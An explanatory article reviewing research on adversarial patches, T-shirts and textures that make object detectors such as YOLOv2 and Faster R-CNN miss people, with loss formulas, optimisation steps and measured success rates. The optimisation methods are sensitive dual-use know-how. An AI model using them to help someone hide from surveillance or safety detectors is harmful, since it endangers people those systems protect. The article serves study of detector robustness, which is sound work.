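# How printed patterns make detectors miss people, road signs and aircraft

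## What does a detector learn when it is trained to find people, signs or aircraft?

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image. For each object, it returns a box, a label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among the uses of object detection.

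Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown that printed patterns can make detectors miss or mislabel an object in plain view. The pattern may be on a square of cardboard, a garment, a few stickers or a sheet of camouflage, and a person looking at the same scene still recognises the object. A computer finds these patterns by optimisation, changing the colours step by step to move the detector's output towards the wrong result.

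A training program adjusts a detector's numerical weights on photographs until its outputs match the labels that people supplied. The detector learns whatever image patterns help produce that match, and it uses them in place of a definition of a person or an aircraft. Such a pattern is called a proxy, or cue, and it may or may not be something that people would count as part of the object.

### Training on labelled images

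A classifier is simpler than a detector: it gives one label to a whole image, or to a crop of one. To the program an image is an array of pixel values. The network passes these numbers through layers of weights and ends with a probability for every label it can give. Training then compares the probabilities with the correct label by means of a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for image X and correct label y is

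J(X, y) = −log p(y | X)

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

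The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability. If nearly all the aircraft in a set of training photographs stand on grey concrete, weights that respond to grey concrete lower the loss, and training strengthens them just as it strengthens weights that respond to wings. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for decision rules like this, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A good test score is weak evidence against shortcuts because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and share their regularities. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already suggested that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

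On ordinary images, a proxy can help. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector that processes the whole image at once and so picks up an object's usual surroundings along with its appearance. Redmon and colleagues present this as a strength, and found that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time that processed regions of the image separately.

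To train a detector, people must label every object in each image and draw a box around it, which is expensive. Redmon and Farhadi (2016) reported in *YOLO9000* that common detection datasets had thousands to hundreds of thousands of images, while classification datasets had millions. Developers therefore tend to train a classifier first and convert it into a detector, so the detector starts with the classifier's features.

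The loss also has more parts. In the original YOLO, it adds up errors in the box's position and size, the class, and a confidence value. The target for the confidence value is zero where there is no object. Where there is one, the target is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the box a person drew, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Most of an image is background, and errors from the many zero targets could have outweighed those from the few real objects, so Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of the confidence error on empty boxes. The detector thus learns to judge whether an object is present from the same photographs that teach it the labels, and it can rely on the same proxies for both.

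### One image through a one-stage detector

YOLOv2, which Redmon and Farhadi published in 2016, is a one-stage detector, meaning it produces all the boxes and labels in a single pass through one network. The YOLO series had reached its tenth version when the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* appeared in 2024.

The program first resizes the photograph to 416 by 416 pixels. The network's layers reduce each side by a factor of 32, which leaves a grid of 13 by 13 cells. The network predicts five candidate boxes for each cell, so every image has 845 candidates. The candidates start from five template shapes, many of them tall and thin. Redmon and Farhadi obtained these templates by grouping the boxes in the training data, so even the initial shapes reflect what was in the training photographs.

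For each candidate box, the network outputs four numbers that give the box's position and size. A fifth number, the objectness score, estimates whether the box contains any object and how well the box fits it. The network also outputs a class score for each possible label, which estimates the probability of that label given that there is an object. PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark, has 20 classes, so a network trained on it outputs 25 numbers per box.

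The program multiplies each box's objectness score by its class score to get a confidence. If a box around the pedestrian has an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9, its confidence is 0.72. The program then discards every box below a confidence threshold, such as 0.5. Several boxes may survive around the same pedestrian, since neighbouring cells can each produce a good one. The last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and removes those that overlap it heavily.

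If a pattern on the pedestrian's clothes lowers the objectness from 0.8 to 0.3, the confidence falls to 0.27 and the box disappears, even though the "person" score is unchanged. A pattern can also shift the class score to another label without changing objectness. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. Hiding is harder in one respect, because every candidate box on the pedestrian has to fall below the threshold, while a false object needs only one box above it.

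Two-stage detectors first find regions likely to contain an object, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a first network scores roughly 20,000 template boxes on a typical image by how likely each is to contain an object of any kind. Removing overlapping boxes leaves about 2,000, and at most 300 of the highest-scoring go to a second network, which labels each region and adjusts its box. This is slower, at 5 images per second for the version with the larger network, against 67 for YOLOv2 at the size described above, although the hardware differed. The detector can miss an object at either stage, and a pattern that suppresses scores in a one-stage detector may not do so in a two-stage detector, or vice versa.

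### Measuring detection and attack

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps a hand-drawn box closely enough, typically with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, 2018). Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct (*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models*, 2021). Both depend on the confidence threshold, since a lower threshold finds more objects but also produces more false boxes. Evaluators therefore vary the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1. The mean of AP over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

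An invented example shows how the measures work. Ten people appear in a set of photographs. The detector finds eight of them and wrongly labels a coat stand as a person. The experimenters then repeat the test twice, first with an optimised patch on each person and then with a noise control, which is a random pattern of the same size in the same place.

| | People found | False boxes | Recall | Precision | AP |
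|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Noise control | 7 of 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Optimised patch | 3 of 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The AP values are calculated assuming that the coat stand always has the lowest score and that the missed people get no box at any threshold. Of the five people the detector misses because of the patch, it would miss one with any pattern that covered the same area. It misses the other four because the pattern was optimised.

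The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, but its value depends on which trials are counted. Seven of ten people went undetected, which gives a rate of 70%. The detector had missed two of those seven even without the pattern, so counting only the eight people it could find gives five of eight, or 62.5%. By the first method, the random pattern has a success rate of 30%, and no pattern at all has a rate of 20%. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its definition and the control results.

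AP can mislead in the other direction. A patch that lowers every person's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 makes a detector with a threshold of 0.5 miss everyone. But AP hardly changes if the false boxes score below 0.4, because AP also covers lower thresholds, at which the detector still finds those people.

### Turning the gradient on the input

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. The same calculation also works the other way round. Backpropagation can report how the loss would change for a small change in each pixel while the weights stay as they are. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write the simplest use of this input gradient as

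X′ = X + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(X, y))

The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard classification dataset. Even the smallest values of ε, starting at 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, roughly halved the share of images that the classifier Inception v3 labelled correctly.

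Such small changes have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a linear model's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that worsens the score, the total change is 784 times a single contribution. If every pixel moves by ε in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically only about 28 times a single contribution (28 is the square root of 784). The directed change is therefore about 28 times as large as the random one. Deep networks are not linear, and Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, report that researchers have yet to agree on why they are vulnerable. But the linear example shows why the effect of random noise is a poor guide to what an optimised pattern can do.

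An attack on a detector may try to lower an objectness score, a class score or their product, and the optimisation may be free to change only the pixels inside a patch. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's weights, and an attack with access to them is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see at most the model's outputs. The attacker commonly trains a substitute model on those outputs, optimises the pattern against the substitute and relies on transfer, which is a pattern's effect on a model it was not optimised for. Usage is less settled for "grey-box" attacks, which fall between the two. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term when the attacker knows the model's structure but not its weights, while Guesmi and colleagues apply it to transfer attacks in general.

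### From altered digits to the first patch

Spam filters and malware detectors faced deliberate evasion before image models did, and research on that evasion produced an early gradient attack. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a fixed classifier's score with respect to the input. They altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", though the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

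The main test used PDF files, which the classifiers sorted into malicious and legitimate by counting keywords. Some keywords occur mainly in legitimate files and so predicted the label well, but anyone can add them to a malicious file without disturbing its harmful content. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The attack did only slightly worse when the attacker lacked full access to the classifier and used a substitute trained on 100 files. The classifiers relied on a cue that is reliable in ordinary files but easy to fake, which is the plainest form of the problem behind printed patches.

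Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the network's score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search can't get started. The attack worked far better when they added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones. The networks had seemed robust largely because the search was weak, and the same could be true of any defence that appears to work.

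The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. The exact answer is hard to compute, so the search approximates it. For every network and image studied, it found a change that was hard to see, and the network labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". Altered digits with an average change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of the network they were made for to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

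Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, though the rates varied widely. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time on a network with two layers of 100, while examples made for the smaller network caused errors 6.6% of the time on the larger one. Random noise larger than the alterations caused no errors on either network.

All of this took place inside a computer, where an attacker can set each pixel exactly. To test how a camera affects such fine changes, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and passed the crops to the classifier. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after printing and photography. A large fraction stayed misclassified, although the method made no allowance for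 the camera. The conditions were mild, with normal indoor light and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), nobody had tested these prints under more extreme changes of view. A later version of the experiment, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), identified printer distortion as the major obstacle. Attacks that took account of the model's output on the photographed print reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

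In 2016, Sharif and colleagues deceived face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. Kurakin and colleagues note that this attack could make large changes but only to the pixels on the frames, whereas their own could slightly change every pixel. Such visible changes suit physical attacks because a camera has to pick the pattern up from a distance.

There remained the problem of movement. A pattern that works from one position may fail when the camera turns or the light changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many random changes of angle, size and lighting. In symbols, with t standing for one such change drawn from a range T and y′ for the wrong label, the method looks for the X′ that maximises

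E over t in T of [ log p(y′ | t(X′)) ]

within a limit on how far X′ may depart from the original. Details that matter only from one viewpoint average out, and what remains has to work across the range. The paper treated the rendering of a solid object as one more transformation and produced the first three-dimensional adversarial objects to fool a classifier in the physical world.

In 2017, Brown and colleagues presented the first adversarial patch, a printed pattern confined to one area that changes a classifier's output when it appears in the scene. Adversarial stickers on stop signs followed in 2018, and a patch against a person detector in 2019. Researchers working on detectors have since studied two questions. The first is which features the patterns reveal when a detector misses a person who is plainly visible to humans. The second is why a cue that is reliable on ordinary photographs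 fails once someone optimises a pattern against it.

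## How can a printed square of cardboard hide a person from a detector?

Brown and colleagues designed their 2017 patch for classifiers, and it did not work on detectors. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the patch, whose target label was "toaster", into a photograph and ran the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN on the image. The detector still found the objects in the scene and labelled them correctly.

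Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of outputs a patch has to change. A patch only has to change one label to fool a classifier, but Faster R-CNN scores thousands of candidate regions, many of which contain little or none of the patch. They concluded that a patch for detectors has to affect both the positions of the boxes and their labels.

Liu and colleagues designed DPatch to draw the detector's boxes towards the patch. The optimisation treats the patch's square as the only correct box in the image, gives it a label such as "tv", and changes the patch's pixels to bring the detector's output closer to that answer. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the top left corner cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on the PASCAL VOC test images from 75.1% to 0.98%. They also found that the detector's candidate regions, which were spread all over the picture without the patch, clustered in the patch's corner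 when it was added.

The position of the patch hardly mattered. A patch with the label "bike" reduced mAP to 25.1% in a fixed corner and 25.5% in random places. The label mattered much more, since a "cow" patch reduced mAP to 0.38% and a "boat" patch only to 33.5%. All these tests used digital images. Liu and colleagues compared the results only with clean images, without a noise control, but a 20-pixel square covers so little of a photograph that covering alone can hardly explain the collapse. Some of the figures are unreliable. For YOLO with an untargeted patch, Liu and colleagues report an mAP of 0, but their own figures for the 20 classes average about 3.4%.

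DPatch makes the detector report the patch and little else in the scene. Hiding one person is a narrower task. The detector has to return no "person" box for someone who fills a good part of the picture, but its other detections can stay the same.

### One patch for many people

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide a person from a detector with a square of about 40 by 40 cm, held in front of the body. They targeted YOLOv2, trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They had the detector's weights, so the attack was white-box.

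Earlier physical attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which are always octagonal, nearly always red and mostly found beside a street. People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, may face towards or away from the camera, and appear in many kinds of places. They also lack the obvious spot for a patch that a sign has. A pattern optimised on a single photograph could depend on one coat or background and fail on the next person.

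Thys and colleagues optimised one patch over photographs of many people. They used YOLOv2 to draw a box around each person, and a program pasted the current patch at the centre of each box. Before pasting, the program rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise, and changed its brightness and contrast, all at random. They then used the gradient of YOLOv2's output on the altered images to adjust only the patch's pixels.

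This is expectation over transformation in which the people vary too. Everyone gets the same patch, so a change that helps hide one person but makes the others easier to detect brings little benefit overall.

The photographs came from INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset with 614 training images and 288 test images. Thys and colleagues chose it because it shows mostly whole bodies. COCO is larger and harder, but its annotators labelled even a lone hand as "person", so there is no consistent place to put a patch.

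### The three terms of the loss

The optimisation minimises

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

where α and β are weights that Thys and colleagues set by trial.

L_nps is the non-printability score, which they took from the eyeglass-frame attack of Sharif and colleagues. A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. For each pixel p of the patch, the score takes the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable colours, and adds up the distances:

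L_nps = Σ over p of min over c in C of |p − c|

A patch made entirely of printable colours scores zero. Without this term, the optimisation could produce colours that the printer can't reproduce, and the printed patch would differ from the one that worked on the computer.

L_tv is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ over i, j of √((p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)²)

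If a pixel has the value 0.5 and its two neighbours have 0.8 and 0.9, it adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the total. A pixel that matches its neighbours adds nothing, so the term favours smooth colour transitions over speckle. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain that fine detail is a weakness in a physical patch because neighbouring colours mix in the image as the camera moves away, and any part of the pattern that depends on keeping them distinct fades.

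L_obj, the highest objectness score in the image, is the only term that involves the detector. If the candidate boxes on a pedestrian have objectness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, L_obj is 0.9, and the optimisation lowers that score until another box has the highest one. Using the maximum suits a hiding attack because the attack can fail if even one box is still detected.

Thys and colleagues also tried replacing objectness with the "person" class score, or with the product of that score and objectness. Bagley and colleagues write that most later systems for making such patches resemble the one Thys and colleagues used.

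### What the recall figures establish

To test the patches, Thys and colleagues pasted them into the INRIA test images with the same random changes as during optimisation. They used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the ground truth, so recall without a patch is 100%. Recall with a patch is the share of those detections that YOLOv2 keeps, and excludes people it misses even without a patch. They set the confidence threshold at 0.4, based on the precision-recall curve for the clean images.

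| Pattern on each person | Recall | Points below the noise control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Random noise | 87.14% | – |
| Patch that minimises the class score | 77.58% | 9.56 |
| Patch that minimises class score × objectness | 39.31% | 47.83 |
| Patch that minimises objectness | 26.46% | 60.68 |

Random noise hid about 13 of every 100 people, which is roughly the effect of covering part of the body with something meaningless. The objectness patch hid about 74. Both patterns were placed the same way and given the same random changes, so the difference of 61 people comes from the pattern on the square. Faces, legs and outlines stayed in view in both cases, but they were not enough for YOLOv2 to detect people reliably, because an optimised pattern could outweigh them.

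Thys and colleagues compared their optimised patches with random noise, but not with an ordinary picture that had similarly smooth areas of colour. Such a picture might hide more people than speckled noise does. Even plain squares may affect detection, since *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) found networks that were sensitive to specific greyscale patches, and suggested that this could be an accident of training. But an ordinary picture would need a very large effect to close the 61-point gap.

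Of the three optimised patches, the one that minimised objectness alone hid 13 more people in every 100 than the one that minimised the product of the two scores. This is not the obvious result, because the product is the confidence that determines whether the detector keeps a box, so minimising it looks like the most direct attack.

### The teddy bear

One of the patches that minimised the product came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. Thys and colleagues write that the "teddy bear" class, one of the 80 in COCO, "seemed to overpower the class 'person'".

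This suggests why objectness was the better target. A patch in the middle of the body that looks like a teddy bear lowers the "person" score, but objectness stays high because the detector still registers an object there. Gradient-based optimisation can settle on such a solution even if a better one exists. When the patch is optimised only to lower objectness, swapping one label for another doesn't help.

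The optimisation started from random pixel values and used photographs of pedestrians, so it did not copy a picture of a teddy bear. The bear came from cues for "teddy bear" that YOLOv2 had learned from COCO and stored in its weights. The optimisation produced a pattern with enough of these cues to outscore the real person behind it. People could recognise the bear too, so in this case the detector's cues overlapped with human ones. Other studies have since found patches that resemble faces.

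Thys and colleagues expected a patch like the bear to transfer badly to detectors trained without that class. They thought the objectness patch was less tied to any one class, although they had optimised it only on people.

### What the 2019 test left open

The recall figures all come from patches pasted into digital images. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch, filmed people holding it and reported that it seemed to work "quite well". But they gave no count of frames, distances or failures, and they had no printed noise control. The footage shows that a printed square can hide a person from YOLOv2, but not how often it does.

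When the patch failed in the test images, it was usually off the centre of the person, and it had been optimised only in centred positions. Holding the square in the right place also seemed important in the filmed test. The pattern's effect therefore depends on how it combines with the body around it, rather than being the same wherever it appears.

The patches also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Thys and colleagues gave no figures for this, and it seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72% with a DPatch optimised on YOLO. The attacks' different aims may explain the disagreement. DPatch is an appearing attack, so it needs only one high-scoring region, whereas a hiding attack has to suppress every region on the person, and Faster R-CNN examines far more regions than YOLOv2.

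Tests on cars gave similar results. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports that patches optimised against YOLOv2 did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, which belong to the same family as Faster R-CNN. The patches succeeded 10.5% to 13.8% of the time on YOLOv3, which is closely related to YOLOv2.

### Counting frames

In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided the counts that the 2019 video lacked. They printed the Thys patch on a poster, attached it to the front of a T-shirt, and filmed three people under eight conditions, again using YOLOv2 as the detector. They also tested their own patch, DePatch. The table gives attack success rates.

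| Condition | 2019 patch | DePatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m from the camera | 12.0% | 70.4% |
| 3 m | 59.3% | 89.8% |
| 4.5 m | 0% | 83.3% |
| 10% of the patch covered | 1.9% | 88.9% |
| 30% covered | 0% | 75.0% |
| One hand in front | 2.1% | 95.8% |
| Both hands in front | 0% | 81.3% |
| Outdoors | 25.0% | 56.8% |
| Mean | 12.5% | 80.1% |

The 2019 patch worked in more than half the frames at only one distance, and it failed in every frame at 4.5 m. These results are much weaker than the 2019 recall figures. Simulated tests by the same group help to explain the difference. On the INRIA test images, a noise patch left AP at about 96%, while the Thys patch reduced it to 18.6%. AP rose to 32.9% with random changes in rotation, brightness and contrast, to 51.5% when the group also covered a tenth of the patch, and to 74.7% when they covered three tenths.

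Cheng and colleagues attribute this fragility to how much the parts of the pattern depend on one another. The original method optimises all the pixels together and always tests the whole patch, so no part has to work alone. DePatch removes random blocks of the pattern during optimisation, so the remaining blocks must have some effect without them. With 30% of the patch covered, DePatch still held AP down to 45.9%.

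A frame in the physical tests counts as a success if the detector's confidence is below 0.5 or its box overlaps the person too little. A detector that places the box slightly to one side has still detected someone, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that DePatch sometimes produces such misplaced boxes. They give no physical results for a random poster or for no poster. The frames are also far from independent, because they show only three people and 36 come from each video. DePatch did better with a hand in front of it than at any of the three distances, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The comparison also comes from the designers of the rival patch. These problems probably don't explain the gap between 12.5% and 80.1%, but the exact values should not be read as general rates.

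### Light and colour outside the computer

Random changes to brightness and contrast are meant to prepare a patch for real lighting. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested how well such simulated changes match physical ones. The researchers set up a fixed indoor scene with everyday objects and a picture of a person, then changed one condition at a time, first with real lamps and printed patches and then by altering the digital image. The reported results are for a "global" patch for YOLOv3, which suppresses detections of objects elsewhere in the scene. This patch is closer to DPatch than to the Thys patch, so the results are more relevant to the gap between simulation and reality than to how well a patch can hide people.

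Both in the room and on the computer, the patch still worked when turned about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost its effect when rotated more than about 20 degrees within the picture plane. It also had to be near its target, and larger patches suppressed more detections.

Schack and colleagues found that the digital patch worked at every brightness they tried, but the printed one stopped working once the image became overexposed, and mAP returned to the level of a scene without a patch. Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.4 with the printed patch in view. When they recreated the colour digitally as closely as they could, mAP was 0.14, so the simulation considerably overstated the attack. They point out that a uniform shift in pixel colours leaves out how real light reflects and scatters from materials.

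### Re-tests on newer detectors

*DisPatch* (2025), which proposes a defence, includes a physical test of the 2019 method on undefended detectors. The researchers optimised patches on the INRIA images, printed them at 12 by 12 inches and selected 600 video frames shot indoors and outdoors. Against YOLOv3, the success rate was 99% indoors, 80% in outdoor light and 100% in outdoor shadow. Against Faster R-CNN, it was between 36% and 43%.

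These rates are far above the 12.5% that Cheng and colleagues measured, perhaps largely because the two papers define success differently. *DisPatch* counts a person as hidden if no well-placed box has a confidence above 0.9, whereas Cheng and colleagues used 0.5. A patch that lowers a person's confidence from 0.95 to 0.7 therefore succeeds only under the *DisPatch* definition. The two tests also targeted different detectors. *DisPatch* gives no rate for the same people without a patch, so it is unclear what share of the frames below 0.9 the patch caused.

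Most measurements on more recent detectors come from digital images. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the 2019 method with their own on INRIA, apparently with a separate patch for each detector. Like Thys and colleagues, they treated each detector's output on the unpatched images as correct, so every detector starts at an mAP of 100%. The 2019 method brought YOLOv2 down to 5.7%, YOLOv8 to 16.2%, YOLOv9 to 15.8% and Faster R-CNN to 39.4%. On these figures, newer versions of YOLO are only a little harder to attack than YOLOv2, the original target, if the attacker can optimise the patch against them.

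Yan and colleagues ran no noise control, and they too were testing a competing method. Their figure of 5.7% for YOLOv2 is less than a third of the 18.6% that Cheng and colleagues found for the same method, detector and dataset, so the result depends heavily on the details of the test. In the printed trials that Yan and colleagues ran, a 24 cm patch was at most 1.5 m from the camera, a third of the distance at which the 2019 patch failed completely in the *DePatch* trials.

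This weakness also affects detectors of a different design, such as DETR, which uses a transformer to relate all parts of an image to one another. In the digital tests in *DisPatch*, the 2019 method lowered DETR's mAP from 0.945 to 0.656, a smaller drop than YOLOv3's, from 0.910 to 0.498.

YOLOv10 has no objectness score, which was the most effective target in 2019. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) instead targeted the detector's confidence in "person", with an otherwise similar loss. As a control, they also tested plain grey squares. On COCO images with squares on about half of the people, the grey ones lowered AP from 0.59 to 0.52. In the simplest of their experiments, which included versions of YOLOv10 retrained to resist patches, optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. These losses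 are not directly comparable with the larger ones of 2019, because about half of the people had no patch and this AP requires more exact boxes. On average, the optimised pattern lowered AP more than the covering did, even without an objectness score to attack.

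## What changes when the pattern is worn as clothing?

A sheet of cardboard stays flat, and the person holding it can keep it facing the camera. A garment folds as its wearer moves, so some parts of the pattern stretch and others disappear. When the wearer turns, the camera sees a sleeve or the back instead of the chest. An arm may cover part of the print, and the pattern shrinks in the image as the wearer walks away. Researchers dealt with folds first and then turning, but have made less progress with distance.

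### Folds

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made a patch using the method of Thys and colleagues, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. The attack on YOLOv2 succeeded in only 18% of frames. The method of Thys and colleagues prepares a patch for rotation and changes of size, which move the whole patch together, but a fold moves neighbouring parts of the pattern by different amounts.

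To find out how cloth deforms, Xu and colleagues filmed people in a T-shirt with a printed checkerboard. A program located up to 128 corners of the checkerboard in each frame and matched them with the same corners in another frame. From the matched corners it calculated a thin plate spline, a formula that gives a smooth displacement for every pixel in between:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ over i of cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

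Here φ and ψ are the coordinates of pixel p, and p̂ᵢ is the position of corner i. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds the uneven bending. The optimisation applied these deformations at random, along with the usual changes in size and brightness. For YOLOv2, the optimisation lowered the highest "person" score in the image, and for Faster R-CNN it pushed every box towards the label "background".

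The physical test used 24 new videos with 928 frames. Two or three people walked together, one of them wearing the adversarial T-shirt. Xu and colleagues set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.7 and counted a frame as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes. The table gives the success rates.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
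|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The cloth model raised the filmed result by 21 points for Faster R-CNN and 20 for the other detector. The companion in ordinary clothes is a useful control, because a frame too dark or blurred to show anyone doesn't count as a success. Both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing at this threshold. Xu and colleagues don't report testing a T-shirt with a random pattern, so some of the misses might have happened with any busy print on the chest. The 2019 pattern is also a busy print and scored only 18%, which suggests that this share is small.

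The pattern that worked best in digital tests did not work best on cloth. With a weaker penalty on fine detail, which a camera may not capture well, the success rate against YOLOv2 rose to 82% in digital tests but fell to 51% in filmed tests.

In further tests with five other people, the T-shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from the front and 4 m from the camera. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view. The success rate was 63% for a person running on the spot but only 32% for someone sitting down, which hides more of the print. Patterns made for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN did little against the other detector, with success rates of 10% to 13% in digital tests. When Xu and colleagues optimised one pattern against both, it reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN.

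### Turning round

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that covering a whole garment with copies of a patch, so that some of the pattern stays visible when the wearer turns, works poorly. In a digital test on the INRIA images, the intact 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's AP from 1.000 to 0.352. When they tiled the same patch over a large sheet and put randomly cut pieces of it on the people, AP was 0.827, not far below the 0.963 for random colours. A random piece usually contains parts of several copies, and the 2019 pattern has to be whole to work well.

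Their own design, AdvTexture, is an adversarial texture that is meant to work from any piece of the cloth. They first trained a network to generate patterned cloth of any size, then searched for a small unit that repeats without seams. The search treats the unit's left edge as joined to its right edge and its top as joined to its bottom, so a crop that runs off one side continues on the other, as it would on the repeating cloth. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered AP to 0.362, almost as far as the intact patch did.

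Hu and colleagues optimised a separate texture for each detector and used cloth with repeating random colours as a control. For the physical test, three people turned a full circle 2 m from a camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway, which gave 192 frames for each garment. An attack succeeded if no box above the confidence threshold had an IoU of more than 0.5 with the hand-labelled person. The researchers averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

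| Detector | Random colours | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0% | 85.5% |

The control makes these results easier to interpret than those for the T-shirt. Loud, meaningless colours over the same area hid almost nobody, so the effect must come from the optimised pattern. The YOLOv3 figure needs qualifying because Hu and colleagues halved the size of the video frames before running that detector. YOLOv3 has separate branches for objects of different sizes. The optimisation had probably worked mainly against one branch, and the people in the full-size frames were outside that branch's range.

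Against YOLOv2, the success rate was close to 100% when the wearer faced towards or away from the camera, but lower from the side, where less cloth is visible. The amount of visible cloth also explains much of the difference between garments: a dress reached 89.3%, a T-shirt 77.1% and a skirt 28.7%. Success fell with distance, from 79.1% at 1.6 m to 25.7% at 7 m.

Some of the clothes also worked against a detector they were not made for, an effect called transfer that Wu and colleagues had studied systematically in 2020. Clothes made for Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 61.7% against YOLOv2, but clothes made for YOLOv2 never hid their wearers from Faster R-CNN.

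### Patterns that pass for ordinary clothes

AdvTexture and most unrestricted patches are conspicuous to people, and they may work because they look unlike anything people normally wear. Researchers have tested this indirectly by restricting the optimisation to patterns that look natural.

Wei and colleagues report that a natural-looking patch from 2021 was made with two generative adversarial networks (GANs), BigGAN and StyleGAN, which are trained to produce images that resemble photographs. The optimisation changes the generator's input instead of the patch's pixels, so it searches only among images that the generator can produce. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, and guided it with a text description. They had to balance a natural appearance against the strength of the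 attack, and call their patches' attack performance "acceptable".

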